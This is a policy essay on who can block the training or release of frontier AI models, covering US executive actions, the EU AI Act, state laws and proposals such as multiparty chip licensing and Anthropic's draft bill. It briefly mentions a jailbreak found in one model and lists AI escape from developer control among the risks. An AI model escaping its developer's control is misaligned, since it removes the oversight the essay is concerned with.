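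The executive is not always united, which may limit how far it can use this power. Sacks called Anthropic reckless in mid-June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that by the end of the month he was warning that limits on access would undercut the president's strategy for winning the AI race. But critics inside or close to an administration can only try to persuade the president, who can ignore them.

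### The unpublished framework

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agencies finished the voluntary framework by their August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had read it. Officials met large technology companies on August 4. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the plan leaves out cheaper models whose weights anyone can download.

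Companies that have read a rule can plan their releases around it, while the others must guess. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition from the left and right that wanted the framework published, and notes that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The exemption may spare many of them the review, but it would not help a smaller company that hopes to build a frontier model.

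The trusted-partner list caused similar confusion. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* calls membership one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America", because partners can use advanced models before their competitors. That gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with whoever keeps the list. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had asked the administration what standards it uses to judge a model a security risk, what legal authority it has, which agencies decide and what recourse companies have.

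In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework had not been released. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it was still unreleased on October 13 and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, is a critic of the system, but the absence of a published text is easy to verify.

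The White House also wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, reportedly "because they're American companies" (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, September 25, 2026). The British institute cannot block an American release, so it was never a veto player. But it had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and publicly reported a jailbreak on release day. If it gets models only after the American review, the American government will for a time be the only government that knows their weaknesses.

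Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatility undercuts safety and governance worldwide. Allies whose companies lost access overnight have a reason to look for other suppliers, such as China. Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K3 model in July, and CNBC reported that it had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. An American veto over a model's foreign users is weaker if they can download something nearly as good. Export controls have similarly pushed Chinese companies towards domestic chips. China might not be a dependable supplier either. Fortune quotes an analyst who sees early signs that Chinese officials are debating whether to deny foreigners access to the country's best models.

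### The European Commission

The EU's AI Act makes the European Commission the direct supervisor of general-purpose models, including frontier models. The act scheduled the Commission's enforcement powers to begin on August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Where necessary, it can then ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that breaks the rules or fails to carry out such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion.

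The Commission can use these powers without a vote of the 27 member states, so it avoids the deadlock that several overseers with vetoes can produce. It must hear the provider first, and the EU's Court of Justice can review a fine. Anthropic had neither protection in June, although the Commission would take much longer than three days to act.

The two powers also differ in geographical reach. A developer that disagreed with the Commission could leave the European market and keep serving everyone else, while an American developer cannot easily leave the United States. Either Washington or Brussels could prevent a worldwide release, but Brussels could not stop a release outside Europe. The act also does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission could not have helped Anthropic hold the Pentagon to its two limits, and it has little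 power over a European army's use of AI.

### American states and federal preemption

California and New York regulate frontier developers more directly than Congress does, but neither state lets its officials block a model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine is about a millionth of Anthropic's valuation in May 2026. A developer could break the law and treat the fine as a small expense, though the publicity might hurt it more.

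Legislators in California and New York had voted for stronger bills. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban when it passed the legislature in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it. In both states, the governor's veto power left developers free to release models without approval.

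The federal executive has tried to weaken even the laws that remain. On December 11, 2025, the president signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened states with such laws with the loss of some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though a Chatham House photo caption says this one "curbs US states' ability to regulate AI". A court would have to strike the law down, or Congress would have to pass a statute that overrides it (preemption).

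Gridlock in Washington protects states' power to regulate AI, because a bill to preempt state laws has to pass both the House and the Senate. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. But if a later Congress did preempt state laws, gridlock would make that hard to undo. Both chambers would have to agree to let states legislate in the area again, and a president who favoured preemption could veto the change.

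Supporters of preemption reasonably object that a strict law in California may set the terms for customers in Texas, who never voted for it, because a developer can hardly train a separate model for each state. Any of the 50 legislatures could act as a veto, and the strictest could decide for the rest. A single federal standard would avoid this, but a law that overrode the states without setting one would make unregulated release the default.

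Federal preemption would remove few veto players at present, because the state laws mostly require disclosure. It would stop states from creating new ones and might take away information that people outside the federal government use. Regulators in California and New York get reports from developers without depending on Commerce or the White House. Without those reports, Congress and the public would rely more on an executive branch that, as of mid-October 2026, had not published its own rules for reviewing models.

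## Proposals to build blocking rights into AI governance

In June 2026 Howard Lutnick blocked Anthropic's models under a general export-control law, and no court has decided whether he had the power to do so. Several proposals would explicitly create blocking rights over AI, with a named holder and a set procedure. They differ most in what happens when the holders disagree.

### Shared control of large training runs

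Sastry and colleagues list "multiparty control" as one way to enforce rules through computing power. Several parties would share the power to approve a very large training run, and the chips would not carry it out until enough parties had agreed. The parties might be rival governments, or a developer, its cloud host and a regulator. The paper's 19 authors, who include Belfield, disagree considerably about which of its mechanisms would be desirable.

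Chips could enforce such a rule with digital signatures. Each approver would keep a secret key and use it to sign a licence for a particular run. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, but a chip can check one against a matching public key stored in its hardware. A chip that found too few valid signatures would not work as part of a large cluster. The licence could also expire after a certain amount of computation, so the approvers could halt a long run by declining to renew it.

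The number of approvers who must sign is a separate choice. If k of n must sign, any n − k + 1 of them can block a training run. Suppose five governments have ideal points at 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 on the earlier line from a complete halt (0) to training without limits (10). No training happens without a licence, and a developer that wants 9 makes the proposal.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that block a run | Most the developer can get |
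|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | Just under 4 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | Just under 8 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 9 |

Requiring four signatures instead of five doubles what the developer can get, because it no longer needs the strictest government to sign. Lowering the requirement from three to one makes no difference in this case.

Sastry and colleagues warn that each veto holder would gain a great deal of power. A government whose signature was essential could demand money, access to the model or an unrelated political favour. A quorum of four reduces this danger because the developer can leave out whichever government demands the most. But with a quorum of three, three allied governments could approve their own developers' runs and refuse everyone else's. Under unanimity, their own developers' runs would also need approval from the other two governments.

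Multiparty control would cover a training run whether or not the developer planned to release the model. It would do much less to control the use of a finished model, because running one takes few chips. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls, partly to protect privacy, so extending the licences to every use would go against their own advice. Most existing chips also lack the mechanism and will keep working for years.

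### A veto over military uses of research

In March 2026, Sahoo and colleagues proposed giving institutions a binding veto when research is likely to end up in weapons, in surveillance of marginalised groups or in breaches of international law. Universities could write the veto into the licences they sell, along with annual reports and a right to audit the buyer. Funders could make it a condition of a grant. Online repositories could attach restrictions to the models and code they host. Researchers who refused a transfer would be protected from retaliation, and there would be a way to appeal.

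The paper's sample grant condition describes a committee with at least two academics, one expert in ethics or policy, and two representatives of communities the research might affect. The committee would review work on autonomous systems before publication, licensing or a commercial partnership. This is broader than the paper's stated aim of restricting transfer and deployment but not publication.

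The sample does not set a voting rule, although the rule would determine who holds the veto. Sahoo and colleagues want communities to be able to block projects, but under a simple majority the other three members could outvote the two community representatives. If approval required four of the five votes, the two representatives could block a project together, but no single member could.

Sahoo and colleagues draw on nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls to argue that binding vetoes work. Non-proliferation is the least like a veto of the three, because the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect a country's facilities and refuse to certify that it is following the rules, but cannot impose sanctions. It refers violations to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto sanctions against itself or an ally. Sahoo and colleagues call the consequences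 of a violation automatic, which is hard to reconcile with that veto. The number of nuclear-armed states rose from five to nine after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, well below forecasts of 20 to 30 or more by the 1980s. Other factors, such as American security guarantees, may explain part of the difference.

Research ethics boards are a much closer parallel, because they must approve a study on people before it starts. The United States strengthened them after the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, even after penicillin became available. A university that ignores its board can lose federal funding. But these boards consider only the risks to people taking part in a study. They have no say over how others later use the findings, which a veto over military use would have to control.

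Export controls cover later use, and penalties include up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations. But the government holds the veto, and while it can stop a company from selling to a foreign army, it is unlikely to block sales to its own.

The proposed veto is a form of prior consent, so a project would have to wait while the committee debated it. The committee's approval would be needed in addition to any others the project required within the university, but a military customer could look for a more willing committee at another university. Sahoo and colleagues recognise that institutions which refuse military money are at a disadvantage to those that take it, and hope that funders will apply the same rule to all of them. But a frontier developer that pays for its own research could ignore a condition on grants. The proposal would therefore restrain academic work more than the military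 use of Claude or Gemini.

### Congress's consent to government AI

A government that uses AI itself has a reason to misuse any veto it holds over others. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* addresses this by proposing a law that would prohibit the government from using AI for certain sensitive purposes unless Congress passes an exception for each system.

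The executive would describe the system, its guardrails, who could use it and which modifications it might receive. The two branches would negotiate, and Congress could amend the terms before voting, which would give it more influence than a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Each exception would be an ordinary law, so the House, the Senate and normally the president would all have to agree.

Here deadlock in Congress would leave the system unused, whereas in the earlier example of a defence ministry with its own copy of a model, it let the ministry carry on. The ban would be hard to enact, because a president who wanted the freedom to use AI could veto it. A slow legislature might also hold up harmless systems, or approve a version that was already out of date.

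### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

On June 10, 2026, two days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic called for giving the government legal power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the company's ideas as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

Anthropic's (2026) framework would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. An outside evaluator would check their conclusions and publish a review.

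Anthropic offered several options for enforcement. An agency could act if a developer skipped the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could fine the developer, forbid further deployments until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the law might bar the agency from relying on its own view of the risk, or require it to go to court.

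The draft bill that Politico published on October 16 took a narrower approach. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, to suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

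Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. That omission may matter less than it seems, since a court could weigh these harms only after finding an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. The imminence requirement is a bigger obstacle to blocking, because a model that made it easier to design a biological weapon might be very dangerous long before anybody could point to an attack.

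The main rival bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on July 23. It uses similar thresholds for a catastrophe, according to PolicyRisk, but it would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders without first winning a case in court. According to BillTrack50, these orders could cover a model's development as well as its deployment.

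Suppose Commerce recognises 80% of dangerous models and wrongly suspects 20% of safe ones, and a court, judging independently, is equally accurate. Acting alone, Commerce blocks 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. If the court must also agree, Commerce blocks only 64% of dangerous models and 4% of safe ones. When nine in ten models are safe, requiring the court's agreement is worthwhile unless missing a dangerous model is more than nine times as bad as blocking a safe one. Missing one is probably that bad if the model might kill large numbers of people, but it may well not be if the concern is a disputed jailbreak like the one behind the June shutdown.

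Anthropic's June framework contains a better compromise. In an emergency, an agency could impose a provisional order that lapsed after a set period unless a court upheld it. Officials could stop a dangerous model quickly, and a developer they had wrongly blocked would get a hearing.

The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators, while Anthropic's draft bill would let them certify themselves and accept payment from the developer, provided the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects such evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits. Anthropic had warned of this "evaluator shopping" in June and suggested assigning highly rated evaluators at random. Without random assignment, the evaluators are in parallel, like the five reviewers in the earlier example, so a developer can keep trying evaluators until one approves.

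Hashim does credit the draft with stronger rules than the FRONTIER Act on company security, loss of containment and automated AI research. He thinks its weakness on blocking reflects Anthropic's experience of a hostile executive. That is plausible, and the company's concern is legitimate as well as selfish, because a secretary who could suspend any model without anyone else's approval could claim an emergency to punish a critic.

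Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company's draft bill put its June ideas into legal language but left out some things it wanted. In June, Anthropic had said that federal law should override state law only if it was at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. The draft would have overridden state rules on frontier AI without meeting that standard. Cimino promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

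### Waiting periods

Anthropic's chief executive went further on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out five principles for legislation. One was to place evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Under his proposal, the government could block internal training and use, as well as public releases, if the risk was unacceptable and officials followed a defined process. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him saying that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

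Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a developer could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. This would restrain internal use without requiring any overseer to notice a problem or persuade the others. But if the overseers were still arguing when the period ended, the developer could proceed.

The forecaster Eli Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs.

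Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait voluntarily. It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. The delay may still have made Anthropic's next model safer. But Anthropic can end either practice by itself, as it did with its earlier commitments to pause.

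| | Multiparty control | Research veto | Congress's consent | Anthropic's October draft | FRONTIER Act emergency orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose consent | A quorum, to train | A committee, to transfer research | House, Senate and president, for government use | Commerce and a court, to stop a model | Commerce Secretary, to stop a model |
| Prior consent or later correction | Prior consent | Prior consent | Prior consent | Later correction | Later correction |
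| If they disagree | No training | No transfer | No use | The model continues | One official decides |
| Who makes the proposal | Whoever wants to train | The researcher or buyer | The executive; Congress can amend | Commerce asks for an order | The secretary writes the order |
| Internal use | Large training runs | Little effect on companies | The government's own use | Covers use, if the risk is imminent | Yes |
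| Could a blocker be an operator? | Yes, if a developer or government holds a key | Sometimes | The executive could | The executive could; the court is separate | Yes, through the executive |

The last row shows a particular weakness of the FRONTIER Act, because the secretary belongs to the same executive branch that uses frontier models. Anthropic's draft adds an independent court, but only to restrain officials who want to block a model.

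### Incumbents, delay and "vetocracy"

Critics have long suspected Anthropic of wanting rules that its smaller competitors could not afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

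Compliance costs fall more heavily on small companies. A fixed cost of $10 million a year would take 20% of revenue at the FRONTIER Act's lower revenue threshold of $50 million, but only 0.2% at its upper threshold of $5 billion. The Act's sponsors answer that its requirements increase with a developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Anthropic's June thresholds would exempt most start-ups, and a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford an evaluator.

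The thresholds address the complaint about cost better than the one about power. An established developer that held a key under multiparty control could refuse to let a newcomer train a model. Letting officials approve or suspend models at their discretion also favours companies with good political connections, as the secret list of trusted partners did in 2026.

Another objection is that blocking rights could delay new models. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two opponents of heavy AI regulation, warned after the June shutdown that unexplained blocking would "make companies slow-walk new models" (R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*). Published grounds, deadlines and a right to appeal would help, but they would not remove the uncertainty because, as Lifland points out, the science of assessing these risks is too immature to avoid contested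 judgements. A developer might still hold back a useful model because it could not predict the decision.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama uses "vetocracy" for a system in which so many groups can block decisions that the government cannot act in the common interest. He has applied the term to the United States in particular. The objection that blocking rights would create a vetocracy is strongest against requiring unanimous control of training and against making Congress approve each government AI system. It hardly applies to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which rely on one official.

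Vetocracy also makes it hard to regulate AI at all. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by September 17, 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. The broader package behind the FRONTIER Act met opposition over its limits on state laws, which the conservative Republican Chip Roy called a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Someone who dislikes vetocracy therefore has a reason to want one official with clear powers, even if that means more regulation of developers.

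Because Congress is slow, it is also important that a law can adapt. Hashim points out that Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. Since the draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, only another act of Congress could make the rules stricter.
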